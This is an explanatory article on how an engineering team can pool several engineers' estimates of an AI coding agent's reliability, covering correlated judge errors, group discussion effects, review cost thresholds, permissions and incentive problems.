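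The majority vote of nine model judges was right 72.0% of the time, almost the same as the best single model (71.8%). Kohli estimated that the majority vote of nine independent judges with the same individual error patterns would have been right about 94% of the time. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% expected if their errors were independent.

Better formulas for combining judgements recovered little of the lost accuracy. Across four datasets, Dawid-Skene and weights based on accuracy closed at most 11% of the gap between the actual and predicted results. Weights based on correlations closed 21% of the gap on one dataset but did worse than a simple majority vote on another.

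Newer models can be even more alike. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to pick the better response in each of 400 pairs. Each model was right at least 91% of the time, but their errors correlated at 0.56, so the three were equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. Six leading models were equivalent to 1.9. Adding five smaller, less accurate models raised this to 3.8, because the two groups tended to make different mistakes.

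But the larger panel's majority vote was slightly less accurate than that of the three leading models (91.5% versus 93.3%). The extra judges' independence helps only when they are accurate enough. Hossain and colleagues also warn that the effective number does not predict how accurate a majority vote will be.

If one group of judges shares a weakness that the rest do not, majority decisions can get worse even as the average correlation falls. Hossain and colleagues tested a rule for this situation that ranks decisions by how many supporters come from outside the vulnerable group. The five engineers could similarly check whether anyone who tests under live traffic also approves of the migration. If the four colleagues are the only supporters, their agreement is weak evidence on that point, and methods that reward agreement would penalise the one person who is right.

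### Where shared errors come from in a team

*The problem of dependency* (Pilditch, Hahn and Lagnado, 2025) distinguishes sources that share evidence from those that share a background and those that confer directly. Two doctors, for example, might read the same test result, have the same training or discuss the patient. Each of these can produce the same correlation, but their consequences differ. According to research the paper reviews, people often fail to notice that shared evidence is redundant but seem to judge the effect of a shared background more accurately.

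This is a concern for engineering teams, which share a lot of evidence.

| Shared source | How it can mislead everyone | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| The same demonstration | Someone chose tasks the agent does well | Give engineers different migrations |
| The same test suite | Nobody sees faults the tests don't cover | Have one engineer write separate tests |
| The same AI assistant used to check the work | Everyone misses what the assistant misses | Have some engineers check without it |

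Listing migrations by number prevents the team from counting the same case twice, but five people could still check different migrations with the same inadequate test.

An AI assistant can help each engineer find more faults but make engineers less likely to catch faults their colleagues miss. Suppose each engineer working alone misses 40% of bad migrations, independently of the others. The assistant misses 20%, and engineers who use it always accept its verdict, so they all miss the same migrations.

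| Engineers using the assistant | Majority misses a bad migration | All five miss it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32% | 1.0% |
| Two | 21% | 1.3% |
| All five | 20% | 20% |

If the team decides by majority vote, having everyone use the assistant is slightly better than having only two engineers use it. But if a single objection triggers a closer look, which would be sensible for migrations that could destroy data, having everyone use it is far worse. With only two using it, the majority vote improves nearly as much, and the other engineers' checks stay independent.

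Using an assistant from a different company may not prevent shared errors. In tests by Hossain and colleagues, the errors of leading models from different providers correlated at 0.42, about the same as those of models from a single provider. The models were comparing responses, not checking code, but the result is a reason to test an assistant on known faults before assuming it will catch the agent's mistakes.

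There is less evidence on how groups use AI advice than on how individuals do. The quiz teams described earlier were much more likely to miss one agent's correct answer when the other agent repeated the team's own mistake. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (Sasahara, Naito and Fujie, 2026) cites experiments in which individuals and small groups often treated correlated evidence as independent. It also cites a study in which one dissenting AI adviser made people less likely to conform, while wider disagreement confused them.

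Sasahara and colleagues' own contribution is a theoretical method for noticing suspicious agreement. Independent judges should disagree fairly often. If five engineers judge independently and are each right 70% of the time, they should split three to two on about 44% of questions and be unanimous on only 17%. A team that is unanimous much more often may be sharing errors, but it may also have been given mostly easy questions or be more competent than it thinks. Sasahara and colleagues recommend adjusting for these other explanations before blaming dependence.

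### What happens when people hear one another

Squared errors show how discussion can improve everyone's estimate without improving the group's. For any set of estimates,

squared error of the average = average squared error − diversity,

where diversity is the average squared distance between each estimate and the group's average. Suppose the agent's true reliability is 75%. Estimates of 60% and 90% are both wrong by 15 points, so the average squared error is 225. The diversity of the five estimates is 144, which leaves a squared error of 81 for their average of 84%. That is an error of 9 points.

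If all five engineers then move to 84%, each person's error falls from 15 points to 9, but the average is still 84% and the diversity is gone. Before the discussion, the team could see from the range of 60% to 90%, which included the truth, that the answer was uncertain. Now they all agree on a wrong answer and have no disagreement to alert them.

Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011), in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, found this pattern in an experiment with 144 students in Zurich. Groups of 12 answered six factual questions, such as the length of the Swiss–Italian border and the number of murders in Switzerland in 2006. Each student answered every question five times. Between attempts, they saw everyone's answers, only the average, or nothing. The researchers paid for accuracy, so the students had no financial reason to conform.

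Lorenz and colleagues found that seeing other people's answers made participants' own answers much less diverse and made participants more confident, but did not significantly reduce the group's error. It also left the truth nearer the edge of the group's range of answers. They measured the group's answer with the geometric mean because a few huge guesses distorted the ordinary average.

The students shared a bias from the start. On all six questions, the geometric mean of their first answers was 12% to 55% too low. Madirolas and de Polavieja (2015), in *Improving Collective Estimations Using Resistance to Social Influence*, explain that when a crowd is biased, social influence concentrates its answers around the biased value, so people appear to agree on an answer that may be far from the truth.

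Influence can also help. In *Network dynamics of social influence in the wisdom of crowds*, Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017) randomly assigned people to work alone, in a network where everyone was equally connected, or in a network where everyone could see one central person's answer. Participants estimated quantities such as the calories in food, and those in networks could revise their answers after seeing other people's.

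Estimates improved in the equally connected groups because more accurate people tended to change their answers less and so pulled the others' answers towards their own. In the groups with a central person, the average moved towards that person's answer, whether or not this brought it closer to the truth. Overall, having a central person made the groups less accurate.

An ordinary conversation can have a central person even when everyone is free to speak. Becker, Almaatouq and Horvát (2020), in *Network Structures of Collective Intelligence*, tested this with 4,000 online participants in groups of 20. Half the groups discussed a question by text chat for three minutes, while the rest exchanged only numbers. The researchers tested whether each group's average moved closer to the truth.

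They predicted that the effect of discussion would depend on what share of the group began on the same side of the average as the truth. If most people did, a randomly chosen influential person would probably pull the average in the right direction. Discussion improved the average in 69% of groups where a majority began on the correct side, but in only 40% of groups where a majority began on the wrong side. The effect of exchanging numbers depended much less on the starting estimates, but it improved the average in only 45% of groups, so the benefit found in 2017 did not reappear.

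Groups were more likely to improve when their most talkative member's first estimate was on the same side of the group average as the true answer, but talkative people were no more accurate than others. The study did not show convincingly that discussion was better than exchanging numbers in one situation and worse in the other, because neither difference was statistically significant in the new experiment. Its participants were also anonymous strangers, whereas seniority may give some colleagues much more influence.

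The five engineers begin with an average of 84%, and only the database engineer is below it. If the truth is 75%, the group's answer will get worse if any of the other four dominates. It will improve if she dominates, as long as her view gets less than 80% of the weight. More than that would move the answer below 66%, which is further from the truth than 84% was. If the truth is 90%, her influence would make the answer worse.

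The team doesn't know the truth before the discussion, so it can't use this test to decide whether to hold one. But it can limit how much the result depends on who speaks most.

### Discussion, Delphi rounds and private revision

Keeping judges apart preserves whatever independence they have, but it also prevents them from learning useful facts from each other. If only the database engineer knows that the agent ignores running transactions, the others will not learn why she is worried just by having her number averaged with theirs. The main procedures differ in how they let people share such reasons.

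| Procedure | What it gains | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Open discussion | People can explain evidence and clear up misunderstandings quickly | A dominant speaker can sway the group, and nobody records what people thought beforehand |
| Delphi rounds | Anonymous feedback reduces pressure from senior or talkative people | It takes longer, and people can't freely question one another |
| Private estimates, discussion, private revision | People can share reasons, and the team keeps a record of their first views | The final estimates may still share errors that arose in the discussion |

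In a traditional Delphi process, a facilitator collects anonymous estimates, reports them to the group and asks for revisions, often over several rounds. In *The Value of Performance Weights and Discussion in Aggregated Expert Judgements*, Hanea, Burgman and colleagues review evidence that accuracy can improve from round to round, but that estimates may also converge without becoming more accurate. Feedback seems more useful when it includes people's reasons as well as their numbers. Even then, misunderstandings can persist because the experts don't talk directly.

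The form of the numerical feedback may matter less. Jayles, Sire and Kurvers (2021), in *Impact of sharing full versus averaged social information on social influence*, found that accuracy improved by similar amounts whether people saw everyone's estimates or only the average. Showing five engineers every estimate has the advantage of revealing when one of them disagrees.

Hanea and colleagues tested private revision after discussion, using the IDEA protocol described earlier. Over four years, 150 people took part in a forecasting tournament run by a US intelligence research agency. They worked in groups of about ten and forecast such things as whether the Turkish government would release a prisoner by a certain date.

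Most participants had better Brier scores after discussion, and on average they were more confident. Hanea and colleagues report that the dependence between participants' answers was effectively the same before and after discussion. In this setting, discussion therefore seems to have added information without making errors much more alike.

The study had no group that revised its estimates without a discussion, so some of the improvement may have come from thinking again. People who posted and read more material also had better scores, but better forecasters may already have been more active. The forecasts were about political, economic and military events, so the results are only indirect evidence about judging an AI agent.

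The IDEA approach still suits a small engineering team because it takes little effort and keeps both the first and revised estimates. Each engineer should write down the main reason for the first estimate, so that the team can discuss reasons as well as numbers. Anonymity will be limited, since the other four can probably guess who wrote 60%, but revising privately at least lets people change or keep their estimates without announcing it.

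Comparing people's first and revised estimates can show whether they learned something or only deferred to others. Suppose the colleagues recheck their ten migrations under live traffic, find one more fault and lower their estimates from 90% to 80%. This is new evidence, so the team should use the revised figures. If the database engineer instead raises her estimate from 60% to 85% and can't name a case or an argument that changed her mind, the team has good reason to keep her first estimate.

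A colleague's refusal to change their answer may also be informative. In the 2017 experiment, the more accurate people changed their answers less. In the later experiment, this was true in only some groups, and only those groups improved. A refusal therefore shouldn't earn extra weight by itself, but it is a reason to ask what evidence the colleague has and, if possible, to test it on a migration.

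## Using the combined assessment in an engineering team

After the five engineers revise their estimates in private, they still have to decide whether the agent's migrations need a second reviewer. The collective assessment gives them the probability that a migration will fail. To use it, they also need to know how much harm a failure does, how many failures the reviewer would catch and how long the review takes.

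### When a second review pays for itself

If the agent's reliability is *p*, a migration fails with probability 1 − *p*. Suppose the second reviewer catches a share *d* of the failures, and each one caught saves the team *L* hours of repair. The review then saves an average of (1 − *p*) × *d* × *L* hours per migration. If it takes *c* hours, the team should keep it when

(1 − *p*) × *d* × *L* > *c*.

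The review stops paying for itself when the agent's reliability reaches

1 − *c*/(*dL*).

If each failure loses the team 20 hours, a review takes four hours and the reviewer catches every failure, this threshold is 80%. If the reviewer catches only 70% of failures, it falls to about 71%. The table applies both thresholds to three of the earlier combined estimates.

| Combined estimate | Hours saved if *d* = 1 | Second review | Hours saved if *d* = 0.7 | Second review |
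|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average, 84% | 3.2 | Drop | 2.2 | Drop |
| Weighted logarithmic pool, 75% | 5.0 | Keep | 3.5 | Drop |
| Weighted linear pool, 72% | 5.6 | Keep | 3.9 | Drop |

The choice of formula changes the outcome with a perfect reviewer but not with the weaker one, although in the weaker case the linear pool comes within a few minutes of the four hours required.

The rule for dropping a review that catches too little only compares that review with no review. At 72% reliability, the team would spend an average of 5.6 hours on repairs for each unreviewed migration, so it may do better to improve the review, for example by testing under live traffic, or to stop giving the agent this work.

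The rule also assumes that every failure would reach production without the second reviewer. If the first reviewer stops half of them, the second can save only half as much, and the threshold for a perfect second reviewer falls from 80% to 60%. The saving then depends on the share of the first reviewer's misses that the second catches. That share could be close to zero if both rely on the same AI assistant.

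Reviewers also reject some sound work, which adds time. If a reviewer rejects one sound migration in five and each wrong rejection takes two hours to sort out, this adds an average of 0.3 hours per migration at 75% reliability.

The uncertainty in the reliability estimate doesn't affect this decision, because the expected saving falls in a straight line as reliability rises and so depends only on the expected reliability. An estimate of 73% with a range from 53% to 89% leads to the same choice as knowing that reliability is exactly 73%. The width of the range matters when the team decides whether to collect more evidence.

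An average loss can hide rare disasters. If a team loses ten hours to each of 19 failures and 210 hours to one more, the average loss is 20 hours. If only migrations that delete columns can cause the 210-hour failure, the team would do better to review all of those and use a lower threshold for the rest.

### Choosing tasks and permissions

To decide which tasks to give the agent, the team has to compare it with the people who would otherwise do them. Suppose the agent fails on 25% of migrations and the engineers fail on 10%, by the same definition of failure, and each failure takes 20 hours to repair. Without a second review, delegating a migration adds an expected three hours of repairs (0.15 × 20), so it is worthwhile only if it saves more than three hours of an engineer's time.

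Permissions change the loss per failure. The table keeps the four-hour review and the perfect reviewer, with invented losses for three levels of access.

| What the agent may change | Loss per failure | Reliability at which review stops paying |
|---|---|---|
| A test copy of the database | 5 hours | 20% |
| The team's shared code | 20 hours | 80% |
| The live database | 200 hours | 98% |

An estimate of 84% would therefore justify letting the agent work unreviewed on the test copy. It would also justify unreviewed work in the shared code, assuming the alternative is a perfect reviewer, but not unreviewed access to the live database.

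V and colleagues distinguish between how much control a person keeps over an agent's output and whether that output persists after the session. The second factor is easy to miss when setting permissions. In their example, a mistaken assumption in an architecture specification does little harm while people are still discussing the design, but more once another agent writes code that depends on it. Similarly, a migration that creates a badly designed table could become harder to undo every week.

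Teams can also reduce the loss by finding failures sooner. Aleti and colleagues propose treating deployed code as provisional, with AI agents watching for unusual behaviour, security problems and excessive resource use. If such monitoring hypothetically cut the loss from 20 hours to ten, the threshold for dropping the second review would fall from 80% to 60%. Monitoring would do little to limit the loss from a migration that irreversibly deletes data in its first second.

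### How many people see an agent's work

A collective assessment needs several people with some experience of the agent, but many teams don't review its work together. LeadDev's *AI-coding agents kill team collaboration* (2026) reported that, for 79% of agents' pull requests, the same person reviews and modifies the work. The figure comes from Raida's *Early Adoption of Agentic Coding Tools by GitHub Projects* (2026), which examined 25,264 pull requests that Copilot, Codex and Claude Code produced in 2,361 popular public projects between May and July 2025.

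Raida classified each pull request by who reviewed it and who committed code to it. In 19,488 cases, one person did both. The paper reports this as 78.9%, although dividing by the full 25,264 gives 77.1%. In another 9.8%, one person reviewed the agent's work without changing it. Larger projects involved several people more often, but oversight by one person was still the most common arrangement there.

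These are public projects at an early stage of adoption, so private companies may work differently. Use of coding agents has also grown. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) cites an estimate that 22% to 29% of more than 120,000 repositories used them in February 2026.

The 79% also does not show that agents caused people to stop working together. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that agents' pull requests involved slightly more contributors than people's, but the difference was too small to matter in practice. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) compared the two kinds within the same repositories and found that 71% of agents' pull requests received a review, but 58% of those were reviewed only by AI agents. People therefore reviewed about 30% of agents' pull requests, almost the same as the 31% for pull requests written by people.

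According to *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026), the person who started the agent is most often the only one to examine its pull request. That person is an independent reviewer if the agent counts as the author, but is checking their own work if the agent counts as a tool. The study also found that 50.2% of agents' pull requests received no review comments, compared with 37.9% of people's.

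*Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) reports that 79.1% of 364 merged agent pull requests showed no feedback loop and no commits from a reviewer. Reviewers visibly intervened in 29 of 49 pull requests from Copilot but only one of 167 from Codex. A team that counted reviewers' comments as evidence of an agent's faults could therefore be measuring how people use each tool rather than how reliable the tool is.

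Assigning each case to only one of the five engineers would prevent double counting, but they would have no shared cases on which to compare their verdicts.

Having all five engineers review even eight of the next 40 migrations would add 128 hours of work, since each migration would need four extra reviews of four hours each. The engineers could instead each read a short description of the eight migrations and write down the probability that the agent will succeed at each one. This takes minutes and still lets the team compare scores later. The forecasts would measure how well people predict the agent's performance, but not how well they spot faults in its code.

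### Trust, reputation and what people leave out

Engineers' views of an agent can get mixed up with their views of the colleagues who use it. *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* reports on two questionnaires given to professional engineers, one in October 2024 and one in April 2025, with 95 people completing both. In the second, one participant said they would not "hang my reputation" on an AI's answer without finding support for it elsewhere. Another was less confident that colleagues who used AI heavily understood their own code. A third worried that junior colleagues working alone with AI would pursue unsuitable solutions further than before.

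These are individual comments coded by one researcher, not measured rates of trust, but they suggest a problem for a collective assessment. An engineer who distrusts a colleague's judgement may give lower ratings to the migrations that colleague delegated to the agent, and heavy users may hide how much they rely on it.

The study also shows that an assessment can quickly become outdated. Over the six months, 82% of those who answered both questionnaires changed which AI tools they used, and the average number of tools per person rose from 1.9 to 2.9. The team therefore needs to repeat the assessment on a schedule, as well as reset it when the underlying model changes.

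A label saying that an agent wrote the code may affect people's judgements too. In *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), 64.9% of surveyed reviewers reported lower initial trust in AI-written pull requests than in human ones, and 10.9% reported higher trust. The gap was only slightly smaller among reviewers who had seen more AI-written work. Their caution may be justified, since reviewers merge agents' work less often. The team could test whether the label affects its own verdicts by hiding who wrote a few migrations before a second person reviews them.

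*How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* (2026) found that developers who used agents more also tended to trust them more. Overall, 36% said they often trusted their tools more than themselves, while 47% disagreed. Heavy users may have learned from experience that the tools are good, or people who already trusted the tools may have used them more. A team that gives extra weight to its heaviest users' judgements could therefore be favouring its most optimistic members.

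Informal conversations may no longer correct such differences. Brylander and Franz (2026) interviewed eleven developers and ran a survey for *AI in the Loop*, and found that AI was displacing informal knowledge sharing, particularly between junior and senior developers. In the LeadDev article, the computer scientist Courtney Miller recommends question channels, short discussions in daily meetings and demonstrations on the team's own systems. These would help engineers learn from each other, but the team should collect its private estimates first.

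An estimate of 90% is weak evidence if the engineer who gave it couldn't follow the code, and a form with only a box for a number can miss this. Cassee, Akirmak and colleagues (2026), in *Surrendering and Reclaiming Judgment*, studied 43 software students who worked in teams of four or five for a semester. Some came to accept AI decisions and code that they could no longer evaluate. The students described this in written answers and group discussions, but the study's multiple-choice survey questions did not detect it. Professionals may behave differently, but asking each engineer how they checked the agent's work takes little time.

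### When the team should investigate

The team can compare its collective assessment with a second estimate and look for the cause if they differ widely. Ihsine and Ihsine (2026), in *Governed Human–AI Prioritization Under Uncertainty*, study this idea for choosing which software work to do first. Their model calculates a priority for each proposal as

*V*^*α*/(1 + *βE* + *γR*),

where *V* combines business impact, urgency and strategic opportunity, *E* is the estimated effort and *R* the technical risk. The constants *α*, *β* and *γ* set how much each part matters. Team members separately distribute voting points among the proposals. If the votes and the calculated priority differ greatly, somebody investigates before the team commits itself.

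Ihsine and Ihsine tested a simplified version in simulations, not with real teams. In each of 30 runs, a program generated 6,000 proposals with errors in both the model's estimates and the group's. For 15% of the proposals, it added a large error to the model's estimate to represent outdated information. The researchers then flagged the one-fifth of proposals with the widest gaps between the two estimates. About 68% of the flagged proposals were also among the one-fifth with the largest model errors, compared with 20% expected by chance.

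The method still worked when the model and the group shared some errors, though usually less well. A badly wrong estimate had a wider gap than a better one 91% of the time when errors were independent, and 88% at the worst level of sharing tested.

The simulation favoured the method because the group's random errors were 60% as large as the model's. A wide gap between the two estimates therefore usually meant the model was wrong. A real team doesn't know in advance which estimate is better, so it should treat a gap as a reason to check both. Ihsine and Ihsine disclose that they contribute to the framework they tested and work for a company that sells software based on it.

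For the five engineers, the second estimate could come from the log. Their plain average is 84%, while counting each of the 20 migrations once gives an expected reliability of 73%. The figures differ because four people reported the same ten migrations. If the cases hadn't overlapped, the team might have checked whether the engineers defined failure differently, whether the kind of work had changed, or whether someone had a reason for doubt that hadn't yet shown up in the outcomes. The two figures would seldom be fully independent, since the engineers based their opinions partly on the logged migrations.

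New outcomes can also trigger an investigation. Suppose the team believes the agent is 84% reliable and investigates if at least four of the next ten migrations fail. If the belief is correct, the chance of a false alarm is 6%. If reliability has fallen to 60%, the rule has a 62% chance of detecting the drop. Requiring five failures would reduce the chance of a false alarm to about 1%, but would also reduce the chance of detecting the drop to 37%.

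The team should choose such rules before it sees the results. In another simulation, Ihsine and Ihsine changed *α* from 1 to 2. The overall ranking of proposals hardly moved, but only 77% of the proposals in the top tenth under one setting were also in the top tenth under the other. Small changes to the engineers' weights could similarly move a figure across the 80% threshold, and someone who already knows the figures could choose weights to get the answer they want.

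### When an average hides a specific warning

An average is a poor way to pass on the database engineer's warning about running transactions. With equal weights, she could lower her estimate from 60% to zero and the average would still be 72%. Zero might also misrepresent her view, since she may think the agent does most migrations well but worry about one fault that could destroy customers' data.

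The team could therefore give every engineer a separate right to stop a migration or suspend one of the agent's permissions. To use it, the engineer would have to name the suspected fault and a test that could reveal it. If the test takes six hours and the fault would cost 20, stopping is worthwhile when the chance of a real fault is above 30%. If it would cost 200 hours, a 3% chance is enough. (Both figures assume that the test would reveal the fault.)

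Too many stops would cancel the benefit of using the agent. If each of the five engineers wrongly stopped 2% of sound migrations, independently of the others, the team would delay almost 10% of them. A stop should therefore last only until the test finishes, and someone other than the engineer who called it should judge the result.

*Trustworthy AI Teammates for Software Engineering* supports part of this arrangement. It argues that developers need to be able to interrupt an agent's workflow and reverse its actions. But the paper is a research agenda, and nobody seems to have tested a right to stop the agent in teams that combine their reliability judgements.

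### When people report what suits them

An engineer whose manager counts merged pull requests has a reason to overrate the agent, because a second review would slow merging, while a colleague who fears the agent will replace them has a reason to underrate it. A LeadDev article warns that pull-request counts and code volume are easy to manipulate, and the software consultant Sarah Wells says in it that rewarding raw usage makes people less likely to share failed experiments.

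One dishonest report can distort the team's figure. If the database engineer has a weight of 0.6 in the linear pool, she can raise the team's figure from 72% to just over 80% by reporting 74% instead of the 60% she believes.

Scoring her against the outcomes would discourage this only slightly. Under the Brier score, the exaggeration would increase her expected penalty by (0.74 − 0.60)², or about 0.02 per migration. A bonus for merging more code could easily outweigh that increase.

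The team needs to remove the conflicting reward where it can. It can also withhold individual reports from the managers who set targets, and have one trusted person match the reports to outcomes. Judges shouldn't decide whether the migrations they forecast succeeded, because they could improve their scores by relabelling failures. If a reviewer blocks a migration, the team should still run it on a copy of the database to check whether the reviewer blocked sound work.

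Using the median limits how far one person can shift the result, but it would also leave out the database engineer's honest estimate of 60%. If she is the best judge and also has the strongest reason to exaggerate, no formula can both make full use of her expertise and protect the result from her exaggeration.

### When weights turn into rank

People can easily read a weight of 0.6 as meaning that the database engineer is six times as good as colleagues with weights of 0.1. They may then defer to her on subjects where nobody has tested her judgement. Colleagues with low weights may also stop checking carefully, which would leave the team with less evidence and make those weights harder to correct.

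*An Eye for Trust* (2026) tracked the eye movements of 37 people reviewing code. Information about the code author's experience changed where reviewers looked but not how well they reviewed. This gives some reassurance that reputation needn't ruin a review. But the experiment concerned the reputation of the code's author, not of another reviewer, and was much shorter than a working relationship.

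The team can limit the problem by keeping separate weights for different kinds of work and setting an expiry date for each. It should also keep the weights out of pay and promotion decisions, because using them there would give people another reason to manipulate their reports. With only 20 verdicts per person, the weights should stay close to equal anyway, so there should be little difference to interpret as a ranking.

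### When a number blurs responsibility

Suppose the team calculates a combined assessment of 84%, drops the second review and loses customers' data a week later. The engineer who merged the migration might blame the team's figure, and the team might blame the engineer for missing the fault. *Trustworthy AI Teammates for Software Engineering* argues that it is fair to hold someone responsible for a failure only if they had enough control to prevent it. It uses Elish's term *moral crumple zone* for a person who takes the blame when a larger system of people and machines fails.

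One-person review makes this more likely. The remaining reviewer is responsible for the merge, but may have had only ten minutes to check the work of an agent that changed 50 files. The paper warns that such a review can be a formality that gives the reviewer no real control.

The team could make a named person responsible for deciding whether to drop the second review and for recording the reliability estimate, the assumed loss and the share of failures that reviewers catch. The engineer who merges a migration would be responsible for checking it with the time and tools the team has provided. If a migration failed because the team had underestimated the loss, the team could see that from the record, and the blame would not fall only on the engineer who merged it.

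The combined assessment is evidence, but a person still has to make the decision. A manager should record their reasons if they overrule the assessment, or if they follow it despite knowing about an untested fault.

### When testing is cheaper than asking

The team could give the agent more migrations to run on a copy of the database and count the successes, instead of asking five people how reliable it is. The value of these tests depends on how uncertain the current estimate is.

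Suppose the reviewer catches every failure and the team has 15 successes and 5 failures, for an expected reliability of 73%. The team should keep the second review. But there is a 23% chance that the agent's true reliability is above 80%, in which case the review takes more time than it saves. Averaged over all possible reliabilities, knowing the true one would save about 0.2 hours per migration, or 20 hours over the next 100. Tests for this decision alone are therefore not worth more than 20 hours. If the provider will replace the model after 20 migrations, the limit is four hours.

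If an AI's true reliability is 75%, a success rate measured from *n* tests has a typical error of √(0.75 × 0.25/*n*). An unbiased opinion with a typical error of 10 percentage points is therefore as accurate as about 19 tests.

| Source | Typical error | Number of tests that would be as accurate |
|---|---|---|
| One unbiased engineer | 10.0 points | 19 |
| Five engineers, errors correlated at 0.3 | 6.6 points | 43 |
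| The same five, with a shared bias of 10 points | 12.0 points | 13 |

If an engineer can give an estimate in half an hour and a test takes one hour, five estimates take as much total time as two or three tests. The estimates would be well worth that time even with the shared bias. But these calculations assume a typical error, which the team would need outcomes to measure. Enough well-chosen tests could also reveal the bias.

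Tests can miss problems too. A hundred migrations on an idle copy of the database would not reveal that the agent ignores running transactions. The database engineer's opinion is most useful here for deciding what to test. *Aleti and colleagues* similarly argue that developers can't inspect everything an agent produces and should look selectively at its assumptions, its uncertainty and the ways it might fail.

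### What five people can and cannot estimate

Five engineers can often show that an agent falls far short of what they need, but showing that it is extremely reliable takes much more evidence.

| Question | What the evidence would show |
|---|---|
| How reliable is the agent on one kind of migration? | 15 successes in 20 give a 95% range of 53% to 89% |
| Is its reliability above 80%? | 14 successes without a failure would support this at the 95% level |
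| Is its reliability above 98%? | This would take 149 successes without a failure |
| What share of faults does the reviewer catch? | Catching 7 of 10 planted faults gives a range of about 40% to 89% |

Collecting even 20 cases may take too long. In Raida's data, the median project had one or two agent pull requests in three months. At that rate, 20 would take between two and a half and five years, and the team would probably have changed models several times by then. Busy teams would reach 20 sooner, but would still struggle to collect 149 recent migrations of one kind.

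The share of faults that a reviewer catches deserves more attention than it usually gets. As that share goes from 40% to 89%, the threshold for dropping the second review rises from 50% to 78%, a spread of 28 percentage points, while the three combined estimates differ by only 12. The loss per failure matters just as much. With a perfect reviewer, a loss of ten hours gives a threshold of 60%, and a loss of 40 hours gives 90%. The team may therefore gain more from planting faults to measure how many the reviewer catches, and from estimating the hours lost to past failures, than from refining its opinion pool.

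The team also can't learn much about small differences between its members, or about how strongly each pair's errors correlate. Specific faults are easier to detect. If ignoring running transactions makes nine in ten migrations fail under live traffic, three separate tests have only a one-in-a-thousand chance of all passing.
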